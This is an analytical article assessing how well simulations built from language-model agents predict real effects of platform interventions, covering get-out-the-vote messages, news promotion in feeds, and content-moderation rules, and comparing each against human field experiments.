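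Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched 15 million users to voter records and found a direct effect on turnout of 0.24 percentage points, or about 0.35 among people who logged in that day. The effect through friends was about twice as large. Both experiments found a direct effect well under one point.

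### The rerun

Shirani and Bayati ran their agents on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and gave the more capable versions to agents with more education and more mentally demanding jobs. After 15 warm-up rounds, the simulation covered the 30 days before an election. They measured simulated turnout as the share of agents that said on election day that they had voted.

In the informational condition, agents saw a banner reading "VOTE OR BE SILENCED! One ballot = one voice. Use yours." The social condition added the number of users who had said they were likely to vote, the ID numbers of up to six users the agent followed who planned to vote, and the question "Will you?" Facebook had shown its counter to both groups, so comparing them measured only the effect of friends' faces, whereas the simulated comparison measures the combined effect of the counter, the friends and the question.

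The researchers ran the society with no message, with everyone seeing the informational message, and with everyone seeing the social one. They also simulated two experiments in which the share of agents seeing a message rose from 20 to 40 to 80 per cent over three ten-round blocks. Five repetitions of the whole set took more than 3 million calls to the models.

When every agent saw the social message, turnout rose by 5.6 points on average, compared with 1.2 points for the informational message. This order matches Facebook's, but the test is weak because, with only two messages, chance alone would produce the right order half the time. The social message also contains all of the informational one, so agents that respond at all to encouragement would tend to produce the same ranking.

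The effect sizes are much further off. The simulated effect of 5.6 points is 14 times Facebook's 0.39, but it includes influence between agents, whereas Facebook's figure covers only the people who received the message. The simulated experiments provide a closer comparison. In them, agents with the social message voted 3.9 points more often than agents without it, which is ten times Facebook's effect.

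| Effect of the social message on turnout, in points | Facebook, 2010 | Simulation | Simulated ÷ real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.39 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Through friends | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.6 |

The estimated effect of influence between friends is almost the same in the simulator (1.7 percentage points) as on Facebook (1.8). Shirani and Bayati conclude that this influence is too weak in their simulator, because it is only 0.4 times the direct effect, against 4.7 times on Facebook. But the ratio is low because the simulated direct effect is ten times too big. The near match between the indirect effects deserves little weight, because Facebook's estimate is noisy, and chance alone could have produced anything from −1.3 to +1.2. The simulated 1.7 is also the gap between a run in which every agent had the message for 30 days and staggered experiments in which half of the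 treated agents had it for only the last ten, so part of it probably reflects longer exposure.

The informational message is more worrying for anyone who wants to screen designs with simulations. On Facebook it had no measurable effect, and the data rule out an effect much above half a percentage point. In the simulation its effect was three times the real direct effect of the *social* message, and it was statistically significant in two of the five experimental runs. GPT-4 also tended to produce false positives in *Can AI replace human subjects?*, which replicated 154 psychology experiments, and only 19 per cent of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size. Simulated shoppers also overshoot real ones in online retail tests.

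A company using the simulation to choose between these two messages would have chosen correctly. But it would have been wrong about whether the plain reminder was worth launching, and a regulator assessing whether a platform's reminder could swing a close election would have started from a direct effect ten times too large.

### Why the agents respond too strongly

Shirani and Bayati first attribute the gap to exposure. Their agents saw the message for up to 30 days, while Facebook's users saw it only on election day, when some had already voted. This probably explains part of the gap, since the social message's effect on stated voting intentions grew from about 1.5 points in the early rounds to about 4 at the end. But even 1.5 is well above 0.39, and none of the five scenarios tests the explanation directly by showing the message on election day alone. Shirani and Bayati also point out that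 other ways of contacting voters raise turnout by 1 to 10 per cent. Bond and colleagues cite the same range, but much of that evidence comes from face-to-face contact and social pressure, and they also cite a review suggesting that email appeals do not work.

Another explanation is that the agents have no distractions. In Stanford's *Researchers Build a Virtual World to Run Experiments Over and Over* (Kwok, 2025), Shirani says that agents are "fully focused on what they're seeing", whereas a person may see a friend's post about a football game and forget the election. This is plausible, and it would apply to almost any policy that works by showing people a message.

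They also mention that the simulation leaves out offline life. Bond and colleagues suspect that some of the influence they measured passed between close friends face to face, which the simulator cannot reproduce. But leaving out this influence should make the simulated effects smaller, so it cannot explain why they were too large.

Two features of the prompts offer further explanations. The banner appears directly above the voting question, so an agent reads "Will you?" and then has to state how likely it is to vote, whereas Facebook placed its message above a news feed and measured turnout from voter files. The simulator also reminds each agent of its previous answer, which lets small increases accumulate from one login to the next.

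On election day, the program gives the agent its latest likelihood of voting and asks it to answer in light of that number, so simulated turnout nearly restates intention. Shirani and Bayati infer from the similar results for intentions and turnout that stated intentions are a reliable proxy for voting, but the prompt makes that similarity almost automatic.

Intentions and actions are much more loosely connected in real people than in simulated ones. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small commercial models to simulate a climate experiment that had 59,508 human participants in 62 countries. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was 0.11 among the humans and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's answers. The model's correlation rose to 0.75 when the prompt asked it to reason from a psychological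 theory that links values to behaviour. The models' errors in estimating treatment effects were also largest for action. A simulator that derives votes from intentions is likely to have the same problem.

Facebook's data support this reading. Clicking the "I Voted" button was a public claim to have voted, which is closer to an agent's answer than a voter-file record is. The simulated gap between the two messages was 4.4 points, about twice the 2.08 points that friends' pictures added to clicks on the button. The comparison is rough because the simulated figure includes influence between agents, but it suggests that much of the tenfold error comes from treating a statement about voting as a vote.

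However, one feature of the prompts should make the agents harder to move. Each agent has a fixed political stance, such as "rarely votes", and must base its stated likelihood on it. The five scenarios vary only the message and how many agents see it, so they cannot show how much any of these features contributes.

### Did the models already know the answer?

Bond and colleagues published their study in *Nature* 13 years before Shirani and Bayati simulated it, so GPT-4.1's training data very probably included descriptions of it. The agents may have responded to the social message as people do, or they may have reproduced a finding the model had learned. Researchers call this problem data leakage or contamination: a test is compromised because its answers were in the model's training data.

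Barrie and Törnberg (2025) set out the argument in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, a response to a study in which pairs of agents repeatedly chose a label and scored points when their choices matched. The population settled on one label, which the study presented as the spontaneous emergence of a social convention. Barrie and Törnberg gave the rules of the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and the best move, and many predicted that the population would settle on one label. The GPT-4.1 answer they print gets all three right. Agents that behave like people and agents that repeat a theory from their training data would produce the same results, so the simulation can't show which kind it contains.

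*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), by the original research team, argues that contamination alone cannot explain the dynamics the team observed. This is a fair point, because a model that can describe a theory when asked does not necessarily act on it. But the burden of proof is on anyone who wants to use the simulation as evidence about people, and Hullman and colleagues find that researchers rarely check whether their test scenarios overlap with the training data.

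The overshoot does not rule out recall. A model that remembered the Facebook study's small effect could still fail to reproduce it, because each agent reports only how likely it is to vote, and the effect is a difference between thousands of such answers. Models can also remember that a study worked without remembering how large its effect was. For *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it recalled each of 180 papers and what effect size the main claim had. It reported recalling 14, and none of the effect sizes it gave for them was within 0.2 standard deviations of the published figure. Such partial memory would produce the right order with the wrong size, as in the turnout rerun.

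The simulator can reasonably draw on past research, just as a human expert would use the Facebook study to predict the effect of a new get-out-the-vote message. But its success on a published experiment overstates how well it will do on a policy that nobody has studied.

### Six threats to validity

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), by Wenxuan Wang, Maarten Sap and their co-authors, includes leakage in a checklist of six problems. The turnout simulator does well on some of the six.

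| Principle | Requirement | Turnout simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background | Met: census profiles, political stances, three model versions |
| Interaction | Agents react to one another, not to a summary written by the researcher | Largely met: agents read and answer posts, though the social message is a summary of others' intentions |
| Memory | Agents keep and update a lasting internal state | Partly met: a short summary of the last session |
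| Minimal control | Prompts do not steer agents towards the result | Doubtful: instructions tell agents to engage more with people they follow |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment tests | Untested, and unlikely |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with human data, not only with a theoretical model | Met: the Facebook experiment |

In a September 2026 version of the paper, the team applied the checklist to 576 simulations from 350 papers. Only 14 simulations met all six requirements. To test unawareness, the team gave six recent models the instructions from each simulation and asked them to infer its purpose. They inferred it correctly in 65.2 per cent of cases, and in 84 per cent for simulations of conformity and peer influence, the category closest to the turnout study. Older models succeeded in 50.8 per cent of cases in a pilot, but the pilot covered only 39 papers,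 so the two figures are not strictly comparable. If the trend is real, upgrading to a more capable model may make agents better at guessing the experiment's purpose.

There is some evidence that recognition changes agents' behaviour. One of the audited studies tested whether agents arrange friendships and enmities into "balanced" groups of three, as a well-known theory predicts. When the prompt stated the relationships, 60.7 per cent of groups were balanced, and some agents named the theory in their reasoning. When agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, the share fell to 34.4 per cent. The team also corrected the flaws in four other studies and reran them. The reported pattern weakened or disappeared in three, but the fourth, on how networks grow, gave much the same result as before.

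This remedy has limits for policy tests. A researcher can hide a theory about friendship by changing how agents learn who likes whom, but a get-out-the-vote message is itself the treatment, and any model can identify its purpose. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a scenario's wording would stop a model from recognising its structure. They mention techniques for detecting memorised material inside a model, but consider the problem intractable unless researchers control the training data.

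### Experiments the model cannot have seen

The more practical remedy is to test simulations on results that were not public when the model was trained. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate American respondents in 70 preregistered survey experiments with 476 treatment effects. The simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.85, and accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, which could not have been in the training data. This was the best early evidence that such predictions do not rely only on recall.

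The version that Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, confirms the finding for unpublished studies. However, the predicted effects were systematically too large, by a factor of about two according to a commentary by Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Correlation does not measure this error, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. Accuracy was also lower in 15 "megastudies", which test many interventions at once. The main archive consists of survey experiments, in which people read something and then answer questions, much as the agents do, so it offers less reassurance about behaviour such as voting.

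In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared simulations of small groups discussing foreign-policy decisions with published human results. The simulated effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six group comparisons, but their sizes were often wrong. Zhu and colleagues recommend using such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. However, the human results date from 2022, so their main model, GPT-4o, could have learned them.

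Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, handled the timing problem more carefully. She gave six models the plans economists had registered before their trials, asked them to predict the effects, and scored the predictions against papers released after each model's training cutoff. She excluded trials whose findings had already appeared in talks, abstracts or the press, and asked the models to flag any results they recalled. They flagged none in the sample she kept but some in the excluded papers, so the screening was necessary.

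The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations on 862 questions from 21 papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, against 0.035 for a forecast that used the average effect in the other papers. It also overestimated effects far less than GPT-4 had, and the real effects rose by about 0.086 for every extra 0.10 in its forecasts. These models forecast each effect from a description of the trial, without simulating anyone, so a platform that wants the size of an effect should compare its simulated population with this much cheaper method.

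Even this accuracy may be too coarse for platform policy. Turnout among untreated users in Facebook's 2012 experiment was 73.9 per cent, which gives a standard deviation of about 44 percentage points. An error of 0.053 standard deviations is therefore about 2.3 points, six times the direct effect Facebook measured in 2010. Forecasts may be more accurate for interventions as mild as a banner, and part of Vivalt's measured error is sampling noise in the trials. But a forecast of zero would have missed the 2010 effect by only 0.39 points.

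Registering predictions in advance would also make these tests more credible. Shirani and Bayati knew the Facebook result when they built their simulator, as does anyone who reruns a published experiment, and a researcher who knows the result can keep adjusting prompts until the output looks right without meaning to cheat. A team that posts its simulated effect, prompts and model version before the trial on people begins cannot do this, and the model cannot have seen the result in training. Platforms could build such a record with little extra work, since they run A/B tests constantly and would only need to log a dated prediction before each one.

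## News promotion: a simulated feed compared with a YouTube field experiment

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Lucen Li and four co-authors simulated several ways of getting Twitter users to engage with more news. They intend the simulation for screening. They checked two of the interventions against a YouTube field experiment that two of the five had helped to run, comparing simulated likes on tweets with videos that people watched. This comparison is less direct than the one for turnout, where the rerun and the original Facebook experiment both measured voting. On a common scale, the closest simulated result is 1.33 and the human result is 1.36. This match is weak evidence, because agents that picked posts at random would have scored 1.0. The check also left out the study's most striking result, on placing news at the top of the feed.

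### Five versions of a feed

The simulation runs on *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a software framework that stores users, posts and follows in a database. A recommender modelled on either X or Reddit picks the posts each agent sees, and agents choose among 21 actions, such as liking and muting. A clock wakes each agent with a probability that depends on the hour of the day. The framework spreads the calls to the language model over many processors, which made a run with a million agents possible.

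Yang and colleagues tested OASIS by replaying 198 real Twitter cascades of 100 to 700 users each. The simulated spread was off by about 30 per cent on average, and the chains of reposts were too short. In a rerun of a Reddit-style experiment, agents also followed the crowd more than people did. When a comment started with one dislike, agents tended to add more, while people tended to vote it back up.

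These checks offer little support for the news study, which disables most of the features they tested. Li's team used a different language model (GPT-4o-mini instead of Llama 3 8B) and replaced the recommender with random draws from a fixed pool of 467,312 real tweets. The agents cannot write posts, and whom they follow does not affect what they see. The simulation therefore leaves out spillovers between users, which are a main reason to simulate a platform.

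Each persona has a name, a username, an age, a gender and a level of education, sometimes with a university subject. It includes no politics or interests, although the prompt asks agents to engage with posts that suit their profile. Unsurprisingly, the agents behave much alike. Engagement differs by about 20 per cent between the most and least engaged education groups, whereas even the weakest treatment increases engagement with news about eightfold.

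At each of 20 steps, an agent sees 40 tweets, newest first, and can like, comment, repost or follow. Only tweets from 35 established outlets, such as Reuters and NPR, count as news. One treatment replaces two random tweets with news posts, and another replaces four. The top-placement treatment adds two news posts and puts them first and third in the feed. The celebrity treatment does not move its two news posts, but shows them under the names of stars such as Rihanna or LeBron James.

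| Feed | News posts among the 40 | News engagements per step | News as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified (control) | 0.5 | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 2.5 | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 4.5 | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added, shown as a celebrity's | 2.5 | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 2.5 | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Top placement produces by far the most engagement, seven times what the same two posts get in random positions. The order of the other treatments depends on the measure. Adding four posts produces more engagements than the celebrity treatment, but the celebrity treatment does better on engagement as a share of actions. When Li's team counted engagement with all political posts instead of news alone, the celebrity treatment had the fewest engagements of the four. A company that could test two designs on people could therefore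 use the simulation to choose the first but not the second.

Two details also inflate the celebrity result. The prompt mentions that agents may see posts from celebrities marked as verified, which draws attention to the treatment. About a fifth of the gain over plain injection comes from follows, and an agent that follows the apparent author of one of these posts is presumably following Rihanna rather than a news outlet.

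The team generated 15,000 agents and dropped those that never acted, which left 2,447 in the control group and between 2,827 and 2,878 in each treated group. If random assignment produced groups of about 3,000, the control group lost about 18 per cent of its agents and each treated group about 5 per cent. Analysts of human trials avoid such exclusions because they can make the groups differ in more than the treatment. The effect on the totals here is probably small, since the missing agents would have added only zeros, but it is odd that swapping two tweets out of 40 would lead so many more agents to act.

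### The match with YouTube

The human benchmark is a field experiment by Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*. They had 2,142 frequent YouTube users install a browser extension for a month. For one group, the extension spent two weeks playing a news video in a background tab every ten minutes, which led YouTube's algorithm to recommend more news. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of news, which had no detectable effect, and a control group received no intervention.

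The analysis covered the 1,188 people who used YouTube enough during the study. In the two treatment weeks, news made up 16.42 per cent of recommendations for the background-video group and 7.69 per cent for the control group. The background-video group watched 1.01 more news videos per active day than the control group, and the treatment raised news as a share of the videos they watched by about 16 percentage points. The extra news changed none of the political attitudes and beliefs that Yu and colleagues measured.

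A day on YouTube involves far more content than one 40-post feed, so the counts are not comparable. Li's team therefore divided each effect (the rise in news as a share of what users engaged with) by its dose (the rise in news as a share of what they were offered), both in percentage points.

| | Dose | Effect | Effect ÷ dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube users | 11.99 | 16.29 | 1.36 |
| Agents, two posts added | 4.93 | 6.55 | 1.33 |
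| Agents, four posts added | 9.86 | 10.98 | 1.11 |

On this measure, each extra point of news in the feed produced between 1.1 and 1.4 extra points of news engagement in both people and agents. The team calls the results closely aligned.

### How hard the test is

News is 1.29 per cent of the control feed, so an agent that ignores content and picks posts at random would, on average, direct 1.29 per cent of its actions at news. With two posts added, both figures rise to 6.22 per cent, so the effect equals the dose and the ratio is 1.0. Because a simulator with no information about people would come within about a quarter of the human ratio, the informative part of each ratio is its distance from 1.0. That distance is 0.36 for people, 0.33 for agents with two added posts and 0.11 for agents with four.

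The four-post feed is the fairer comparison because its dose is much closer to YouTube's, but it matches the YouTube results less well. The third and fourth posts raised the dose by another 4.93 points but the effect by only 4.43, a ratio of 0.90, lower than random picking would give.

The agents' ratios also depend on how one averages. Li's team divided each agent's news actions by all its actions, so steps with more actions count for more. This is reasonable because the YouTube analysis also added up each person's viewing over the whole treatment period. But the team also ran a model that computes the news share separately at each step, which gives effects of 4.5 and 7.6 points. Dividing these by the doses gives ratios of 0.91 and 0.77, both below 1.0.

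The human ratio is no more certain, because it depends on which dose is used. Yu and colleagues reported recommendation shares that imply a dose of 8.73 points (16.42 minus 7.69). Li's team recalculated the dose from the public data and got 11.99. The recalculation is defensible because it uses the same method for the dose as for the effect. With the published dose, though, the human ratio would be 1.87, and neither simulated result would be close to it.

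The ratio may not even be stable within the same group of people. In the week after the extension stopped playing videos, news made up 19.02 per cent of the treated group's recommendations, more than during the treatment, yet the effect on their viewing fell from 16 points to 7. Unless the control group's recommendations shifted a lot that week, the human ratio dropped by more than half. Yu and colleagues suspect the Christmas holidays were the cause. That is plausible, but a simulator that doesn't model holidays cannot match both weeks. They also estimated how viewing responds day to day, and found that a 1 per cent rise in the proportion of news recommended led to a rise of only 0.16 per cent in the proportion watched. A response over one day should be smaller than one over two weeks, but researchers still have to choose which of these human estimates a simulation should match.

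A stricter test would compare levels as well as changes. In the YouTube control group, news made up 7.69 per cent of recommendations but only 3.59 per cent of the videos people watched, about half the share expected if they had picked at random. In the simulated control group, news made up 1.29 per cent of the agents' feed and received 1.07 per cent of their actions, about 0.8 times the random rate. The agents therefore avoid news much less than people do. Li's team suggests this may be because language models tend to prefer accurate information whatever persona they have. This is a serious flaw in a simulation used to test a policy of promoting news to people who would rather watch something else.

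A field experiment by Stray and colleagues may provide better human data. One of its feeds added news posts for 1,444 users, up to 15 per cent of the feed, which is much closer to the simulated treatment than background videos on YouTube are. Stray and colleagues plan to report engagement with political posts in a companion study, so anyone with a news simulator could still publish a prediction before the results come out.

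### Top placement or prompt order

The study's main result is that the position of news matters far more than its quantity or source. *Nudges for news recommenders* (2025), a field experiment, found that readers were more likely to select, engage with and remember environmental news when it was placed prominently. It would therefore be sensible for a company to test top placement first. The size of the simulated effect is less certain, because it may come from the way a language model processes a list.

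In the control group, agents acted on 85 per cent of ordinary posts in first place and 0.7 per cent of those in eleventh place or lower. The first three posts received 70 per cent of all engagement. Few real users like, share or answer the first post on nearly every visit. Content made little difference, since ordinary posts in first place received an average of 0.99 actions and news posts in first place received 0.94.

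A person sees the top of a feed first and may stop scrolling. An agent processes all 40 tweets in a single call, so the model may start at the top of the list and stop after a few. Li's team also cites earlier research showing that language models use information unevenly depending on its position in a long prompt. Either tendency would look like human attention in the results.

The agents need to know little about people to produce these results, as a crude rule shows. Suppose a user likes the first three posts in every feed without reading them. With two news posts added at random, an average of 2.489 of the 40 posts are news, so this user likes 3 × 2.489 ÷ 40 = 0.187 news posts per step. The same calculation works for the other feeds.

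| Feed | Simulated agents | User who likes the first three posts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.027 | 0.039 |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 0.187 |
| Four news posts added | 0.363 | 0.335 |
| Two added, in first and third place | 1.618 | 2.01 |
| Two added, shown as a celebrity's | 0.347 | 0.187 |

The rule nearly matches the agents on everything except the celebrity treatment, the only case where the agents clearly react to what a post contains. It would also score exactly 1.0 on the YouTube test, because the added posts land in random places and reach the top three in proportion to their number. The check on the injection treatments therefore cannot reveal a problem with position, and passing it should not increase confidence in the top-placement result.

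Li's team recognises the problem and calls for simulations that separate a post's rank in the feed from its place in the prompt. One could label each tweet with its rank on the screen, then shuffle the order in which the tweets appear in the prompt, so that a news post ranked first might appear thirtieth. If engagement follows the label, the agents are at least imitating how people treat the top of a feed. If it follows the order in the prompt, the effect is an artefact of that order.

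Labels also have a weakness, because a model may have learned from its training data that top posts do well and act accordingly. A more realistic version would show the agent one post at a time and let it react, scroll on or leave. This would take up to 40 model calls per visit instead of one, or up to about 11 million for the study's roughly 277,000 visits, although a smaller sample would be enough for this test. Neither version would show that the effect is the right size. To test that, researchers would have to randomise the position of posts in real people's feeds, which browser extensions already allow, and compare how quickly engagement declines with position in people and in agents.

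The same doubt applies to any simulated ranking reform that reorders a list inside a prompt. It applies less to the Amsterdam simulations than to this one, because their feeds were shorter and their reforms also changed which posts appeared.

### Changing the model

All five feeds ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the study cannot show whether another model would have ranked the treatments the same way. Two other studies from 2026 ran the same simulated feed on several models, and some of their results changed completely.

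Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether agents share the well-known human tendency to rate a claim as truer after seeing it before. This bias matters for any policy on repeated misinformation. Each agent scrolled through five feeds of four tweets, with one statement appearing in every feed. It then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, sentiment or interest. The researchers collected 336,000 ratings using 100 statements and four small models.

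Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.98 points in Google's Gemma, 1.01 in Alibaba's Qwen and only 0.10 in Meta's Llama, and did not change them significantly in OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, as in the human bias. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, which looks like a general liking for anything familiar. If a platform simulated a limit on how often a false claim can reappear in a feed, the limit would look valuable with Gemma or Qwen and pointless with GPT-5-nano.

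Rerunning the simulation would not expose this problem. Bouleimen and colleagues repeated every condition three times and got almost identical ratings, even with the models' randomness setting turned up. The surrounding tweets explained about 25 per cent of the variation in ratings, as much as the statement itself. Varying the feed and the model is therefore a better check than adding runs. The team suggests Gemma for simulations of misinformation because it comes closest to the human pattern. That is reasonable for this one bias, but a close match here does not show that Gemma resembles people in other ways.

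In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, Usman and Williamson (2026) fixed their analysis plan before seeing the results. Groups of 12 agents debated a platform policy, such as labels for AI-generated content, for six rounds and voted on one another's posts. Some groups saw the five most-liked posts from the previous round, while others saw only the topic. The experiment used four small models from different families and three larger versions.

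The feed made the agents' wording slightly more alike in six of the seven models. Its effect on opinions varied much more. Across the four small models, the share of agents on one designated side of the debate who still held that side at the end fell by 3.9 percentage points. Most of that drop came from the smaller Qwen, where the share fell by 12.5 points. The small Gemma showed no change, and the larger models gave no conclusive result. In this simulator, whether a popularity-ranked feed reduces dissent therefore depends on which company's model simulates the users.

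A test of coordinated campaigns gave equally unstable results. Usman and Williamson had either one hostile account or four push the same argument, and agents saw it the same number of times in both cases. The four accounts appeared more persuasive than the single account in the small models and less persuasive in the larger ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Usman and Williamson have no human data to check their results against, and they state that "no magnitude is a prediction for people" or for any named platform.

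Running a simulation on several models and reporting each one separately would reveal results that appear in only one model, but not errors that the models share. In the belief experiment by Proma and colleagues, for instance, nearly all the models were too conformist, so a researcher who took their agreement as confirmation would have been misled.

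## Content moderation: simulated forums, warnings and bans

Moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and acting on them. It is harder to test on people than a feed is. To measure what a rule against harassment achieves, a platform has to withhold it from a control group, and those users go on receiving abuse. Bans are also harder to reverse than feed changes, because a banned user may have opened a new account or moved to another service by the time the test ends. A company testing bans would also be punishing some people and sparing others for the same offence.

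Past records are a poor basis for predicting the effects of moderation. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, point out that platforms release removal data only in aggregate. Researchers with access to the posts often estimate a ban's effect by deleting the worst accounts from a historical dataset and counting how much harmful content disappears. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, compared this method with banning accounts during a simulation. Their simulator uses fixed rules instead of language models, and they fitted it to about 820,000 Italian-language tweets and retweets about vaccines. Across 30 simulated networks, deleting accounts afterwards overstated the effect of the best-targeted bans, because when accounts were banned during the simulation, the remaining users reshared more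 and replaced some of the lost material. A good test of a ban therefore has to include other users' reactions.

### The same forum with and without a rule

*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) presents COSMOS, a system that simulates a forum twice in parallel, once without moderation (the factual run) and once with it (the counterfactual run). Its 30 agents take their demographic details from a large US survey and personality scores from Reddit users. At each of 50 steps, every agent either posts on an assigned topic, such as abortion, or replies to a recent post, with equal probability. Agents cannot like posts or follow each other.

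For each action, the program first prompts the model for the factual text, using the persona and the topic or post to answer. It then prompts for the counterfactual text with the same persona, action and random seed, but with the moderated forum's version of the post. If moderation has changed nothing so far, the prompts are identical and so are the texts. Google's Perspective scores the counterfactual text for toxicity, and a score above 0.6 counts as a violation.

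If the rule is a warning, the program writes a message into the agent's memory. The message appears in all the agent's later counterfactual prompts and in none of its factual ones. From then on, the two forums differ because the warned agent writes differently and because other agents are replying to a different text. In one published example, an agent warned at step 1 writes a milder reply at step 3, and another agent that received no warning answers that reply more mildly at step 4.

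Fidone and colleagues compared eight rules over five runs.

| Rule | Change in total toxicity | Posts and comments lost |
|---|---|---|
| Same warning for everyone | −2% (runs from −6% to +5%) | 0 |
| Personalised warning, free choice of tone | −8% (−11% to 0) | 0 |
| Personalised warning, empathetic | −3% (−10% to +6%) | 0 |
| Personalised warning, authoritative | −2% (−5% to +6%) | 0 |
| Ban after more than 8 violations | about −6% | 4% |
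| Ban after more than 4 | about −20% | 16% |
| Ban after more than 2 | about −40% | 32% |
| Ban after more than 1 | about −50% | 45% |

Fidone and colleagues conclude that personalised moderation works better, but their evidence supports this only for the free-tone warning, which did better than the standard one in all five runs. The authoritative warning, which was also personalised, did worse than the standard one in four. The standard warning raised toxicity in two runs, which suggests that chance can move the total by about 5 per cent. This is plausible, since one changed word can alter every reply below it. A real platform would also struggle to copy the personalised warnings, because the model that writes them is given the agent's whole profile, including its personality scores.

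The bans look much stronger, but they work by removing content. The strictest one cut toxicity by about half while losing 45 per cent of all posts and comments, and deleting the same share at random would have cut toxicity by 45 per cent. More than half of what it removed (27 of the 45 points) was below the toxicity threshold. Some of this loss comes from the design of the simulation. The program decides which post each agent will answer, and if a ban has removed that post, the agent writes nothing in the moderated forum. A person would probably answer something else. By holding all else equal, COSMOS rules out the kind of compensation that Verdolotti and colleagues observed, so it probably overstates both the drop in toxicity and the loss of content from a ban.

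Fidone and colleagues compared the unmoderated simulated forum with Reddit comments. Disagreeable agents wrote more toxic comments, as disagreeable people do, but the correlation between agreeableness and toxicity was −0.32 among agents and −0.18 among people. The correlations with conscientiousness and neuroticism were also at least about one and a half times as strong among agents. The model seems to exaggerate weak links between personality and toxicity, which makes a rule aimed at a personality type look more effective than it would be. The team acknowledges that it has not checked whether agents respond to moderation as people do.

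### Tuning a policy inside the simulator

COSMOS compares rules that researchers wrote in advance. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searches for a good policy automatically, so its results depend even more on how realistic the agents are.

Huang and colleagues trained a small open model on Twitter data in two stages rather than relying on prompts alone. First, they gave the model an event and a user's profile and trained it to produce what that user had done and written. Then they trained it to prefer the user's real response over several responses from the original model that differed from it in action or meaning.

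The platform policy is either a recommender, which chooses posts for each user, or exposure control, which sets the probability that a user's posts get through the platform's filter. The program tries an option, the agents react, and the program turns the reaction into a score. One neural network learns to predict the score of each option. Another estimates where those predictions are likely to be too low, so that the program also tries options it knows little about. When the goal is to bring opponents into contact without hostility, the score is

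score = (gap between the two users' stances ÷ 2) × weight of the reaction × max(0, 1 − 4 × toxicity)

Stances run from −1 to +1, so a reply between extreme opponents scores 1 on the first term. A toxicity of 0.1 cuts the score by 40 per cent, and a toxicity of 0.25 or more cuts it to zero.

In the simulation, the tuned policy raised interactions between opposing sides from 4 to 56 per cent of the total and reduced average toxicity from 0.056 to 0.039. In a second task, 20 per cent of agents began by posting a false claim, and the share of misinformed agents ended at 24 per cent instead of 40 per cent.

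The human data behind these results cover only individual behaviour. After training, the agents chose the same type of action as the real user 66 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for the untrained model, a small gap given standard deviations of 20 points or more. Their posts also became more similar to real ones. To study opinions, Huang and colleagues fed the agents news about the US Supreme Court's 2022 abortion ruling and found that the agents' average support for anti-abortion laws fell and then recovered. They call this the expected trajectory, but they did not compare it with polls. They also did not compare the simulated effect of any policy with its effect on people.

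As a side effect, the cross-viewpoint policy moved the agents' average stance from 0.01 to 0.38, towards support for anti-abortion legislation. If people reacted the same way, a feed designed to mix viewpoints would also shift opinion on abortion. But the shift may be an artefact, since language models tend to conform more than people do, as the rerun of the belief experiment showed.

Tuning also makes a simulator's errors more dangerous, because a search for the highest score tends to find policies that the simulator scores too highly. For example, if agents answer their opponents more politely than people would, the program will end up pairing opponents constantly, because the toxicity penalty that should prevent this will rarely apply.

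### Fact-checking that caught nothing

Liu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MOSAIC*, compared three ways of handling false news on a simulated network that began with 50 agents and ran for 40 steps. About one post in ten was false. In the third-party condition, a separate language model reviewed popular or flagged posts and removed those it confidently judged false. In the community condition, agents wrote and rated notes, as users of X do. The hybrid condition combined the two.

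Liu and colleagues report that all three suppressed misinformation and increased engagement with true news, but their counts of shares, likes and comments on false posts are less favourable.

| Model playing the agents | No fact-checking | Third-party | Community | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 149 | 736 | 125 | 395 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 374 | 35 | 249 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 | 349 | 0 | 12 |

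Third-party checking increased engagement with false posts in all three models. Engagement with true posts also rose, and because there were nine times as many true posts, the gap between engagement with true and false posts widened. But in two of the three models, false posts made up a larger share of all engagement than they did without checking.

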